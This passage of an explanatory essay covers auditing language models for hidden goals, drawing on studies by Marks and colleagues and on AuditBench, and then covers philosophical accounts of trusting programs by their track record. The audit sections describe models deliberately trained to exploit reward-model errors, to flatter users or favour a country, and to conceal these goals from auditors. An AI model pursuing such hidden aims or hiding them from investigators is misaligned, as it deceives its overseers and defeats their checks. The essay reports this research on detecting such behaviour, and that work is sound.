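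Even a sound checker can only compare an equation with the available data. The engineer still has to assume that the library contains the right terms and that the law holds outside the measured range.

### Looking for a goal that training left behind

Auditors can also look for signs of an unwanted goal in the trained model. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues tested whether this is feasible by giving a language model a hidden goal. They first taught the model about supposed errors in the reward models that score chatbots, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited errors that training had not rewarded, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

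Four teams that didn't know the goal then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only converse with the model and didn't find the goal.

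Auditing one model with one hidden goal shows little about how often audits succeed. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any guess was right.

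The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of audits with only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used another AI model to write many varied openings for a text, which the model under investigation then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined a model's internal activity did less well than the best tool that used only its outputs. One of them, which pushed the internal activity towards honesty, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

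Success also depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 per cent of audits of models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The tools gave little or no advantage over ordinary conversation when models had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. Developers can't choose how an accidental goal arises, so it is hard to know how well the tools would work on a model that has one.

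An audit that finds nothing is therefore only moderate evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. Suppose 10 per cent of models have one, and audits find it 58 per cent of the time with no false alarms. An audit that finds nothing then lowers the chance that a model has a hidden behaviour from 10 to 4.5 per cent. Real auditors would also lack the answer key that Sheshadri and colleagues used to score the ten guesses, so they would have to investigate each guess, including those about models with no hidden behaviour.

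Auditing provides information that a training score can't, because two models with the same scores may differ internally in a way that an auditor could detect. Friedl and colleagues' result doesn't rule this out, since it concerns training that depends only on an agent's behaviour. However, relying on an audit requires assuming that its methods work on goals that nobody planted.

### Trusting a track record

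People rely on many instruments whose workings they don't understand, because the instruments have usually been right. Durán and Formanek's computational reliabilism extends this idea to computer programs. Under this theory, a person is justified in believing a program's output if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that produces true beliefs much more often than false ones. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) lists the theory's four sources of evidence for reliability: verification and validation, robustness tests, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

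Durán adapts the theory to trained models in *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*. The evidence now falls into three groups: the technical quality of the program, the scientific theories and practices behind it, and the debate among researchers and the public about its results. None of these requires anyone to follow the calculation inside the network.

The theory therefore requires more than a count of right answers. Durán's example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish criminals from other people by their faces. It was about 95 per cent accurate. When they retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which they took as evidence that the original result wasn't due to overfitting. But high accuracy on photographs from the same collection is only technical evidence. Durán argues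 that nobody would be justified in believing the network's classification of a person, because no accepted theory connects facial features with crime.

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued that a single grave error can destroy trust in a program without noticeably changing its success rate. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, replies that whether an error should destroy trust depends on its cause. A random fault that doesn't recur under similar conditions may just be bad luck. If the error recurs, some of the evidence for reliability was faulty, missing, or valid only in certain conditions. For example, a face-recognition program may have an excellent record with uncovered faces and then fail when people start wearing surgical masks. Durán thinks users should suspend their trust until the original conditions return or the developers adapt the program,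 rather than reject it altogether.

Schmidt and Blatt think the theory pays too little attention to a program's users and to the stakes. When a rescue robot labels an object "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can then lead to a reliable belief in one person and an unreliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the success rate needed for trust should depend on how much harm an error could do.

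The most serious difficulty for this kind of trust is that a track record comes from past conditions. Durán discusses the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused navigation software from Ariane 4. The software had worked on the earlier rocket, but Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory. The number representing its horizontal velocity became too large for the space the program had set aside for it, and the rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Under Durán's rule, the engineers should have suspended their trust when the conditions changed. They knew the rocket was new, but to apply the rule they also had to know that the software's past success depended on how fast Ariane 4 flew.
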